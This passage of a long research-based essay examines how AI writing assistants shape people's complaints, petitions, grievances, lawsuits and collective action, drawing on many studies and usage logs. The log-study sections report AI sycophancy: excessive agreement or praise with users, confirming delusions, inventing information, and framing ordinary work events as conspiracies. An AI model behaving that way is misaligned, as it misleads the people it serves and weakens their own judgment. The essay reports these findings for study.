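One student concluded in an essay that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Asked to correct the grammar, Anthropic's Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" and added "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages". This made the sentence more confident but also friendlier to the technology. The edited essays generally drifted towards supporting self-driving cars, so editing does not always make a text neutral. A similar edit to a worker's letter about breaks might keep the complaint but add that the worker understands the need for efficiency.

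### Opinions that sound stronger

A much larger study, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), found that AI-assisted writing was opinionated rather than neutral. In it, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political proposals, and for each proposal they listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the list or the person's own paragraph. Participants could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they made edits only 23 per cent of the time. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without being told that AI might have been involved.

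| How the writer or text seemed to readers | Change with AI, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Hopeful | +9.1 |
| Angry | −3.7 |
| Disgusted | −3.5 |

Writers preferred the AI version to their own in 63 per cent of cases, although most disliked the idea of a tool making them seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 other writers, warnings about such changes did not affect how often people edited the text or which version they preferred. The researchers roughly halved the exaggeration by generating several drafts and choosing the one closest to the writer's own position. But writers then preferred the AI version less often (48.8 instead of 58.9 per cent), so companies have little reason to adopt the method.

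The two studies are easier to reconcile if the result depends on what the writer gives the model. In the British study, everyone had already taken a position and used the model to express it. In the essay about money, people could leave the question open for the model to answer. A worker who types "write to my manager and say we want our paid breaks back" would then get a firm letter, while one who types "write to my manager about the breaks" might get a balanced one. This explanation is incomplete, because the students' essays on self-driving cars also took positions, and editing still changed some of them.

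Models given only a question to answer also wrote somewhat more cautiously than people. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays from five leading models with essays that invited contributors had written for a New York Times debate series. On questions with two clear sides, 76.1 per cent of the human essays took a strong position, compared with 63.4 per cent of the models' essays. No side was taken in 7.2 per cent of the human essays and 9.4 per cent of the models' essays, a relative rise of 31 per cent but only 2.2 percentage points. These models therefore mostly weakened opinions instead of removing them.

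### Less anger and less of the writer

Even the firmer paragraphs in the British study seemed less angry. That could matter for a grievance, because readers can take anger as a sign that the writer thinks someone has done wrong and may not let the matter rest. Some tools let people choose a softer tone. In *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy*, Soumik, Hasan and Shahid (2025) ran short emotional texts through the rewriting options on Apple's devices. An Apple advertisement that helped to prompt the study shows someone turning an angry message about a stolen pudding into a friendly one. If the same option turned "you have cut our pay" into "I'm a little disappointed", it would remove the blame, in the terms of Felstiner and his colleagues.

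The researchers saw such softening as a benefit, since it could stop outsiders from detecting people's emotions. In one set of texts, a program recognized anger in every original, but in no more than 60 per cent after Apple's "Professional" option and 40 per cent after "Friendly". "Concise" made little difference. The researchers tested only 40 texts for each emotion in each set, and a manager might still see anger that a program misses. The person also has to choose the softer option.

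Softer wording may help a complaint succeed. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) compared emails written by people and by models in a game where the email affected a decision. Many people's emails had the right message but the wrong tone, often curt or annoyed after repeated failures. A model's rewrite made them more formal and empathetic, and the paper concludes that this probably helped to reverse some decisions. A worker who wants her manager to correct her payslip may do better with such an email. But a letter meant to rouse her colleagues has a different purpose, and none of these studies tested how tone affects readers who share the grievance.

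*Playing with the dials of belief* suggests that softening could be uneven. If anger about policing had often been labeled abusive in the training data, a change meant to make assistants more hopeful might mute that anger but leave anger about taxes intact. This is a theoretical argument without measurements. The evidence that AI softens emotion is also mixed. In the edited student essays, models used 24 to 38 per cent more words with negative associations and 37 to 54 per cent more with positive ones.

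The same edits made the essays less personal. General revisions cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent, and even minimal ones cut them by 31 to 56 per cent. Models argued more from statistics and logic than people did, and less from personal experience. The warehouse worker's "I lost two and a half hours' pay this week" might become "unpaid breaks reduce employee income". The count does not separate "I" from "we", but a joint letter needs "we" to show that the workers are acting together.

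Readers in the British study were also much more likely to think a writer was highly educated and well paid if AI had helped with the paragraph. They trusted these writers slightly more, handing over 1.56 pence more from a stake of 20 pence in a game, and changed their own opinions 1.41 points more after reading the AI-assisted text. This should help a worker whose spelling would otherwise count against her. But seeming well paid might make a complaint about poverty less believable, although Röttger and colleagues did not test such complaints.

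### Fewer distinct arguments

Forty letters may all be strong and still make the same argument. To measure variety, Kim and colleagues collected 1,039 human essays from 195 New York Times debates and asked the five models the same questions. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted each essay's main argument and judged whether each pair of arguments in a debate substantially overlapped. On a sample of 100 pairs, it agreed with each of two human readers 93 per cent of the time.

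An argument was unique if nobody else in the same group made a similar one. Because a large group gives each argument more chances of a match, the researchers calculated what would happen in equal samples. Suppose a group has *n* arguments and one of them has *d* matches. In a random sample of *m* arguments that includes it, the chance of finding no match is

C(*n* − 1 − *d*, *m* − 1) ÷ C(*n* − 1, *m* − 1),

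where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The unique rate is the average of these chances. For example, if two of nine writers make the same argument, each has a chance of C(7, 4) ÷ C(8, 4) = 35 ÷ 70 = 0.5 of being the only one to make it in a sample of five. The other seven have a chance of 1, so the rate for the group is (7 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 9, or 89 per cent.

| Arguments that were unique | Human writers | Models given only the question |
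|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, New York Times | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, Boston Review | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Supporting arguments, New York Times | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Supporting arguments, Boston Review | 42.2% | 16.3% |

The Boston Review essays were longer and came from 61 other debates. The rows on supporting arguments compare essays with the same main argument, so they show how differently people and models defended the same position.

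The difference between people and models is probably smaller in ordinary life. Editors invited the human contributors, presumably in part because they would disagree, whereas forty workers with the same pay cut would repeat each other far more. The models also wrote their essays alone, so the comparison shows what happens when people hand over the argument entirely, rather than when they write with AI.

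Asking models for variety helped, but they still missed some of the arguments people made. When told to make its essays as different as possible, a typical model covered only about half of the distinct human arguments. All five models together covered 73.9 per cent, with 98.1 per cent coverage of arguments that several people had made but only 67.8 per cent of those that one person had made. Human writers more often cited a particular case or proposed a particular measure, such as bicycle lanes physically separated from traffic, while models more often relied on general principles and unnamed research.

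In the version closest to assisted writing, the researchers gave each model a human writer's main argument, background and tone. When one model wrote for different people who shared a main argument, only 18.4 per cent of its supporting arguments were unique, still less than half the human rate. For a grievance, the missing details may be the most useful ones. A worker might know that the canteen is a six-minute walk from her station, which leaves her three minutes to eat in a fifteen-minute break. A model can't supply that fact unless she mentions it, and a lawmaker won't learn it from forty general appeals to fairness.

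AI can also make writing from different cultures more alike. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) studied this with autocomplete. Indian writers who used it described their festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms, according to a summary in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024). Migrant workers who write with AI might similarly leave out the details that explain why a rule hurts them in particular, though describing a festival is very different from making a demand.

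In the British study, texts grew more similar partly because AI helped the least confident writers most. AI raised the rating for apparent confidence by 18.3 points among people whose own paragraphs ranked near the bottom on that measure, compared with 2.6 points among those near the top. If the same held for workers' letters, a timid worker's letter would sound almost as sure as a bold colleague's, so the letters could become more similar without becoming weaker.

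### Petitions to people in power

Only one of these studies followed texts that people had addressed to real institutions. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) collected 1.5 million petitions from Change.org, a website where anyone can start a petition. The site's tool for drafting a petition from a short description fully launched in the United States, Britain and Canada in October 2023, and in Australia eleven weeks later.

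The researchers compared how petitions changed in the first three countries with how they changed in Australia. If, for example, the share of petitions that attracted a comment had fallen by four percentage points where people had the tool and by one point in Australia, they would have attributed the other three points to the tool. This method assumes that, without the tool, the countries would have continued to follow the same trend, as they had before the launch.

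Over half the petitions written with access to the tool appeared to be AI-generated. The typical petition grew from 110 words to about 164, and its vocabulary became more varied and more difficult. Petitions also became more alike, with the average similarity between pairs rising 23 per cent, from 0.240 to about 0.296 on a scale from −1 to 1. Most were still quite different from one another, as one would expect of petitions about everything from a local crossing to a war.

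Independent raters found the petitions written with access to the tool better written and more persuasive, but those petitions did no better in practice. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval from 6.4 points lower to 1.3 higher). The share that reached ten signatures did not improve either. The pattern was the same among people who had written petitions both with and without access to the tool. A petition's success may depend less on its wording than on whether its author persuades friends and neighbors to sign, which a drafting tool does not do.

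The tool also did not lead more people to start petitions, which counts against the hope that easier drafting will prompt people to voice complaints they would otherwise keep to themselves. But the comparison lasted only eleven weeks, and people in every country could already use ChatGPT.

Similar wording can also be an advantage. Unions and campaigns have long given supporters a text to sign or copy, because a shared demand is harder to settle person by person. One letter signed by all forty workers shows management that they have talked to each other and agreed on what they want. If an assistant instead writes a similar letter for each of them and they have not talked, management may notice the resemblance before the workers do. The letters might also ask for different things, such as the breaks back, a Saturday shift or a meeting, and the company could settle with each worker separately.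 An assistant could also help with the joint letter by combining what the workers had told each other into a single draft.

None of these studies classified texts by whom they blamed, what they asked for, or whether they asked on behalf of one person or many. The closest evidence is a change in petition titles on Change.org. Before the tool arrived, the most common verbs were short, such as "stop" and "let", but afterwards verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent. "Stop the pay cut" refers to something management is doing, while "Establish fair break policies" could be addressed to anyone. But Corpus and colleagues counted the verbs without comparing the demands. A petition to establish a legal right to paid breaks would ask for more than a petition to stop a pay cut at a single company.

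## Records of real use, complaints and collective action

The people who used Change.org's drafting tool had already decided to make a demand. Logs of conversations with assistants start earlier, when people are still asking what to do. Records of grievances, lawsuits and strikes show what some people later did. Researchers have not linked these logs to these records, so nobody can yet tell whether a worker who asked an assistant about unpaid breaks went on to file a complaint, sign a joint letter or do nothing.

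### What people ask assistants

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from personal ChatGPT accounts up to September 2026, but its subject categories, such as writing and technical help, are too broad to identify messages about a rent rise. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the most common uses are practical guidance, writing and information-seeking, and outside work people mostly ask questions rather than have ChatGPT produce something. Earlier OpenAI data, described in Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), showed that between July 2024 and December 2025 people used personal accounts less for work tasks and more for personal ones. People are therefore probably bringing more private troubles to ChatGPT, though "personal" also covers recipes and holiday plans.

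Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000, each from a different user. In roughly 6 per cent of these, users asked for personal guidance, meaning advice on what they themselves should do.

| Subject of the guidance | Share | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Health and wellness | 27% | 10,200 |
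| Work and career | 26% | 9,800 |
| Relationships | 12% | 4,500 |
| Personal finance | 11% | 4,100 |
| Everything else, including law and parenting | 24% | 9,000 |

Work and money together make up about 2.2 per cent of conversations. If one in 22 of these concerned a shared grievance, that would be one conversation in a thousand, the same rate as the earlier guess for ChatGPT's users. But many of these people were probably deciding whether to take a job or how to pay off a credit card. The count leaves out anyone who only wanted information, such as the legal rules on breaks at work, and housing has no category of its own.

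In 22 per cent of the guidance conversations, people mentioned another source of support, such as family, friends, professionals or online resources. Others may have had such support without mentioning it, so the figure doesn't show how many people rely on Claude alone. Some said they turned to AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. For them, the alternative may have been no advice at all. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whom people would otherwise have asked.

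The same study found excessive agreement or praise in 9 per cent of guidance conversations and 25 per cent of those about relationships. One common form was agreeing that another person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. Anthropic trained newer models to do this less, and the rate fell in all areas of guidance. This is sensible when a user describes a quarrel with her husband, but it could do harm when a user has a grievance, because a model trained to agree less with one-sided accounts may also be less likely to agree that an employer is at fault. In the warehouse case, asking to see management's notice would solve the problem, but nobody has tested whether the newer models do so.

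### Questions about pay and the law

OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026) counted nearly 3 million messages a day about wages and earnings from American users in January and February 2026. The largest share (26.3 per cent) were requests for a calculation, such as turning an hourly wage into a yearly salary. Others were about what a particular role pays (18.5 per cent) or what users could earn from a business of their own (18.4 per cent). None of the eight categories is for disputes, such as unpaid overtime, so the count doesn't show how many messages were about them. Workers in transportation and material moving, a group that includes warehouse staff, asked about pay less often than their share of American jobs would predict.

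OpenAI says asking ChatGPT about pay privately helps workers avoid embarrassment or retaliation. Those fears are reasonable, even though American law protects most private-sector employees who discuss pay with each other. But a worker who asks ChatGPT what warehouse staff usually earn won't learn that the man at the next station has had his pay cut too. OpenAI's report is mostly about what other jobs and employers pay, which helps people negotiate or leave. It cites research in which workers who could have gained about 10 per cent by changing jobs expected to gain about 1 per cent, so better information about other employers would help many people.

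*Legal Guidance in the Wild* (Mohseni and Spanakis, 2026) examines legal questions in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A model selected and labeled likely legal conversations, and two people checked a sample of 200. Among 972 conversations in which someone wanted legal guidance, 9.0 per cent were mainly about employment, 8.3 per cent about housing and 5.6 per cent about consumer problems and personal finance. Immigration was the largest subject at 14.1 per cent. Because the researchers deliberately collected legal conversations, these shares can't be used to estimate how often people bring legal problems to ChatGPT.

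The kind of help people wanted is more relevant to the warehouse case. Of 1,367 conversations with any legal content, 52.1 per cent were mainly about the user's own rights and options, while only 10.0 per cent were mainly requests to draft a document. Many people therefore consult an assistant before they have settled on a claim, when it could still point them towards colleagues or away from them. It has little opportunity to do either, since the typical guidance conversation contained two messages from the user.

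Lawyers who reviewed chatbots' legal advice for *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) complained that the chatbots did not ask for the facts a sound analysis needs and encouraged people to go ahead without a lawyer. Lawyers have an interest in the second complaint, but the first matters even to someone who never meant to hire one. An assistant that doesn't ask a homeowner for the basic facts of a foreclosure is unlikely to ask a warehouse worker whether coworkers have the same problem. The audit covered immigration, foreclosure and personal injury, not employment.

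Most of these numbers come from the companies that sell the assistants. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. Public collections such as WildChat can be checked but lean towards casual and creative use. As a partial remedy, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of its logs in spring 2026 (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). The Stanford group found that in over half of about 250,000 conversations, people handed Claude a task that affects others or is hard to undo. They were most likely to do this when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money. In nearly three-quarters of conversations the user set the direction, and people usually adapted what Claude wrote instead of copying it.

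### Disempowerment potential

In a larger study of Claude's logs, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined whether conversations might weaken people's judgment. They used a model to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgments that are not really her own, or acts against her own values. Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would lead to one of these outcomes. They rated each of the three risks as none, mild, moderate or severe.

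Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, made up 0.076 per cent of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 1,140, and the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about society and culture or about health, and under 1 per cent of those about software.

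In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. People who rate conversations are not typical users, but the result is a reason not to judge advice by user satisfaction, since a worker who is happy with her budget may still have missed a better remedy.

In the worst cases, Claude blamed other people too readily, which is the opposite of what critics of therapeutic advice fear. For instance, it treated ordinary events at work as proof of a conspiracy against the user. In romantic conversations, it wrote complete messages that people sent and sometimes regretted. Some of them later told Claude, "It wasn't me." Signs that someone had actually acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 per cent of conversations, although most people who regret a message presumably don't tell the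 assistant.

Sharma and colleagues studied individuals, and their definition can't be used to measure collective action. The warehouse worker might understand exactly what management has done, decide to budget rather than risk her job, and get good help with the budget. She would count as fully empowered, even though the company would keep the money. Another worker might ask Claude what to do at every step of organizing the joint letter and send each message as written. That conversation could rate as moderate or severe, although she, unlike the first worker, is helping the group. The researchers say that a person can be empowered in their sense while the world around her stays bad.

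The definition does cover AI-drafted political messages that fail to express the sender's views. In an example from the paper, someone who wants to protect a forest has no time to write to the authorities, so she asks an AI to draft her public comment, and the draft doesn't say what she thinks. The neutral essays and softened letters in the writing experiments had the same problem. It would be hard to spot from the transcript alone.

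Sharma's team used Anthropic's log-analysis tool, in which a model reads the conversations and summarizes groups of them. Anthropic's later *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that such summaries sometimes assume the worst, and that a model told to find a problem in every conversation will find one. Sharma's ratings included a "none" option, which should have prevented the second error. In a check, over 95 per cent of the ratings were within one level of a human's, so the percentages deserve less caution than the vivid descriptions of the worst cases.

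### AI-drafted grievances in Britain and Ireland

British employers report a rise in formal complaints, whereas one might expect a fall if assistants mainly taught people to cope. In a survey by Brightmine, which sells information to personnel departments, 87 per cent of organizations had seen an increase over the past year in grievances written with AI, and 71 per cent had seen an increase in grievances of all kinds over two years. The Global Recruiter's *AI-assisted Workplace Grievances Surge* describes the survey, and Brightmine's *Survey analysis* (2026) dates the original research to 24 August.

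The 71 and 87 per cent figures are the shares of organizations that noticed an increase, not the amount by which grievances rose. A firm that went from two grievances to three counts as much as one that went from twenty to two hundred. Personnel staff also usually have to guess whether AI was involved, based on a complaint's length or unexpected references to statutes.

An earlier survey of 200 personnel professionals has the same problem. Irwin Mitchell's *Lawyers Say AI-driven Complaints Raise Unrealistic Hopes, Deepening Workplace Divides* (2025) reports that 60 per cent of respondents suspected AI had been used in at least one grievance, but its opening presents this as 60 per cent of British businesses having handled AI-generated grievances. About a third of respondents thought employees were also using AI to prepare for legal action, such as an employment tribunal case. Irwin Mitchell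 is a law firm that advises on such disputes. The two surveys asked different questions, so the difference between 60 and 87 per cent does not measure growth.

The evidence for Ireland is thinner. In The Irish Times' *AI tools make it ‘quicker and easier’ to submit worker grievance claims* (2026), an employment law expert said that tools such as ChatGPT could be contributing to a rise in complaints to the Workplace Relations Commission, the state body that hears them. This explanation is plausible, but it is not a measurement. Official tribunal statistics in both Ireland and Britain count claims by subject, not by how the claimant wrote them.

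Still, the surveys point in the same direction, and so many personnel managers probably didn't imagine it. Both surveys also show that employers dislike the result. In Brightmine's survey, 92 per cent of organizations that received AI-assisted grievances called them overly complex or exaggerated, and 82 per cent thought that employees expected too much. Some of this criticism will be fair, since a model can cite a law that doesn't apply. But a manager may also call a complaint exaggerated because it is well argued and inconvenient, and neither survey covered the employees' views. In *Breaking the AI loop in grievances*, written for Brightmine itself, Mason (2026) suggests that if staff need AI to write a grievance, the employer's procedure may be the real problem.

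The most common subjects of grievances in the Brightmine survey were relationships with managers (67 per cent of organizations), bullying or harassment (52 per cent) and relationships with colleagues (49 per cent). Pay was not in the top three. This could mean that assistants turn disputes about conditions into disputes about personalities. It may simply be that grievance procedures have always attracted personal disputes, while unions often deal with pay through bargaining. The published results don't separate AI-written grievances from the rest by subject, so they can't show which explanation is right.

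Two-thirds of the personnel staff also said that employees tend to file a formal grievance without first trying to resolve the matter informally. If an assistant makes the formal route quick, the worker may skip a talk with her manager, and perhaps also the canteen conversation in which she would have asked colleagues whether it was worth complaining.

### Lawsuits without lawyers

American federal courts provide better records, because they log every case. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million civil cases filed between fiscal years 2008 and 2025. People without a lawyer brought 11.3 per cent of them before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.9 per cent afterwards. The share had been almost flat for years and then climbed by about three percentage points a year, as one might expect if people were gradually taking up a new tool. The number of such cases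 rose from about 4,150 to 6,420 a quarter, while cases with lawyers fell by only 3 per cent, so most of the growth doesn't seem to come from people dropping their lawyers.

| Type of case | Change in the share filed without a lawyer, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Other statutory (a mixed group of claims under federal laws) | +8.3 |
| Civil rights | +7.4 |
| Real property | +7.2 |
| Contract | +3.3 |
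| Labor | +0.6 |
| Immigration | −3.7 |

Labor cases, which include suits over unpaid wages, barely changed. That counts against the idea that assistants are leading people to take large numbers of American wage disputes to federal court. But the courts classify most workplace discrimination suits as civil rights cases, which rose substantially, and many wage claims go to state courts or agencies.

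To see whether AI was involved, Cohen-Sasson scored the text of complaints in the first two categories. AI-written prose tends to have sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary and frequent use of certain words, and he flagged complaints with a high combined score on these three traits. Among complaints not written on a court's standard form, the flagged share was 13.9 percentage points higher after ChatGPT's release than before. Some complaints from before the release passed the threshold, so the flagged group includes people who wrote without AI.

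| Complaints filed after ChatGPT's release | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff not seen before in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the two sides' arguments were fully joined | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, where there was a judgment | 6.4% | 8.4%* |

*The difference in win rates is not statistically significant. The last three rows cover only cases that had ended.

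The flagged complaints looked more like a lawyer's work but did worse. AI may have added citations without improving the case itself. It may also have led people to sue with weak cases that every lawyer had turned down. In that case, the drafting did no harm and the comparison is misleading. The win rates are based on very few judgments, with about three wins out of 47 in the flagged group. Even if the odds are no better, more people may be winning in total because more are suing.

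Easier access doesn't seem to have helped poor litigants in particular. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't pay, fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent as the total grew. Felstiner and his colleagues warned of something similar, writing that help at a late stage mostly benefits people already prepared to complain. But flagged complaints came more often from apparent newcomers than from people who sue repeatedly.

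This growth is individual partly because a person without a lawyer generally can't represent a class of other people in an American federal court. Forty workers who each draft a complaint with an assistant can bring forty cases, but they would need a lawyer to bring one case on behalf of everyone who lost the breaks.

### Complaints to companies and landlords

Customers also use AI to complain about banks and lenders. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards such complaints to the company and publishes many of them. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) examined 687,241 complaints from January 2022 to August 2024 and estimated that by the end of the period AI had helped write roughly 18 per cent of the text.

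These complaints seem to do better than the lawsuits. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) describes earlier observational and experimental research that found AI-assisted complaints were more likely to win relief from the company. This makes sense, because a judge has to decide whether the law supports a claim, whereas a bank that receives a clear, polite complaint through a regulator may find it cheapest to refund a fee. The observational results may also reflect differences between customers, since people who use AI could have better records or larger losses.

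A refund resolves one customer's complaint, but if a bank charges a million people an unlawful fee and refunds only the few thousand who complain effectively, it still has good reason to keep charging. The public database reduces this problem because regulators and journalists can see that thousands of people have made the same complaint, whereas they don't see an employer's grievance file.

*Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) collected Reddit posts about AI legal advice. Of the posts about housing, 44.1 per cent described a good outcome, compared with 17.2 per cent of those about divorce, family and inheritance. Good outcomes were less common when the other side had more formal legal representation. These are the writers' own accounts, and someone who has just recovered a deposit is more likely to post than someone who gave up. Still, they suggest that individual claims work best against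 a landlord without a lawyer, and a company that raises the rent across a whole building will usually have one.

### Where the extra complaints come from

More people are complaining, many in writing that looks AI-generated, and at least some get what they ask for. These records make it hard to argue that assistants simply keep people quiet. But people are mostly complaining individually, and complaint counts can't show what they would have done otherwise.

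Suppose that without assistants, thirty of the forty warehouse workers would have put up with losing their breaks, four would have filed individual grievances and six would have signed a joint letter. With assistants, the personnel department receives ten individual grievances. The six extra grievances could have arisen in three ways.

| Who filed the six extra grievances | Put up with it | Filed a grievance | Signed the letter |
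|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no assistants) | 30 | 4 | 6 |
| People who would have done nothing | 24 | 10 | 6 |
| People who would have signed the letter | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| People who signed the letter as well | 30 | 10 | 6 |

The personnel manager receives the same ten grievances in each of the last three rows. In the second row, assistants have led people who were coping privately to complain, without reducing collective action. In the third, they have drawn all the signers away from the joint letter, and a survey of employers would record this as a surge in complaints. In the fourth, the same six people have filed grievances and signed the joint letter, and management faces more pressure than before.

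The American court figures fit the second row better than the third, because lawsuits rose without a matching fall in cases brought by lawyers. But those figures don't cover joint letters, and nobody records the letters that workers considered but never wrote. Crowding out also seems more likely inside a workplace than in court. A worker who has just filed a grievance may feel that she has done her part, or her manager may ask her to wait for the outcome before taking the matter further. Seventy-one per cent of the organizations in Brightmine's survey said that grievances were taking longer to resolve, so an organizer may have to keep nine other people interested for longer.

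Grievances can also lead to collective action. If a company rejects ten people's grievances with the same paragraph, and they find out, they have a better reason to meet than before.

### Strikes, union drives and protests

If assistants were reducing collective action on a large scale, it might have declined since late 2022. The American figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts strikes and lockouts involving at least 1,000 workers, and the National Labor Relations Board, which runs union elections. The Board's figures are for years ending in September.

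| Year | Major strikes and lockouts | Workers involved | Petitions for union elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 16 | 80,700 | 1,638 |
| 2022 | 23 | 120,600 | 2,510 |
| 2023 | 33 | 458,900 | 2,593 |
| 2024 | 31 | 271,500 | 3,286 |

Petitions don't appear to have collapsed, but it would also be wrong to credit assistants with the increase. The largest jump, 53 per cent, came in the year that ended two months before ChatGPT's release, when jobs were plentiful and prices were rising fast. The next large jump followed a ruling by the Board in August 2023 that, in many cases, an employer who refuses to recognize a union with majority support must petition for an election. As a result, employers filed some of the 2024 petitions. For most of 2025, the Board lacked enough members to decide cases, which gave unions a reason unrelated to chatbots to avoid it.

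The strike figures depend heavily on a few disputes. About 160,000 of the workers in the 2023 total were Hollywood actors, whose demands included limits on the use of AI. AI can therefore increase strikes by becoming a grievance itself, whatever assistants advise. The series also leaves out small disputes, so the Bureau would not count a walkout by all forty warehouse workers, even if the same thing happened at a hundred warehouses.

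In 2022, as inflation rose, Britain lost more working days to strikes than in any year since 1989. Strikes then became less frequent as public-sector unions settled their pay claims, several of them after a change of government in 2024. This decline coincided with the growth of ChatGPT, but strikes in the United States increased over much of the same period. Assistants reached both countries at the same time, so at least one of the two trends must have some other main cause, and probably both do.

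The United States has no official count of protests. The Crowd Counting Consortium, a university project that collects reports of them, found more than 2,085 in February 2025, compared with 937 in February 2017, at the same point in Donald Trump's first presidency. Hundreds of millions of people were using AI assistants by February 2025, so the assistants didn't make mass protest impossible. But we can't tell from these counts whether there would have been more or fewer protests without them.

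A realistic effect would be far too small to see in any of these series. In the earlier example with invented figures, organizers lost 1,500 of the 30,000 participants they expected, or 5 per cent, because of individualizing replies. The number of American workers in major disputes almost quadrupled between 2022 and 2023 and fell by 41 per cent the year after. Swings that large would hide a steady loss or gain of 5 per cent.

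### Organizers' use of AI

The clearest documented case of workers using AI to organize predates ChatGPT. In 2016 OUR Walmart, a group that campaigned for better working conditions at Walmart, released an app called WorkIt. Employees could type in questions about company policy and their legal rights, and IBM's Watson answered them using information from experienced workers. Questions it couldn't answer well could go to one of those workers. Walmart told its employees not to download the app.

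WorkIt was much less capable than today's assistants, but like the union's digital clubhouse, it put people who wanted advice in touch with others in the same position. The group could also see which questions kept coming up. With a general-purpose assistant, only the company that runs it can count how many people have asked about their breaks.

WorkIt's existence doesn't show that it won anyone better conditions or brought many people into the campaign. The evidence on general-purpose assistants is mostly about what they can do when asked. For example, the American models helped with every strike and boycott that Liu and colleagues tested in democracies. Tenants' use of AI is better documented, but the Reddit posts are about people fighting their own cases. Organizers may well use ChatGPT every day to draft leaflets and translate notices, but few would think to record such ordinary office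 work.
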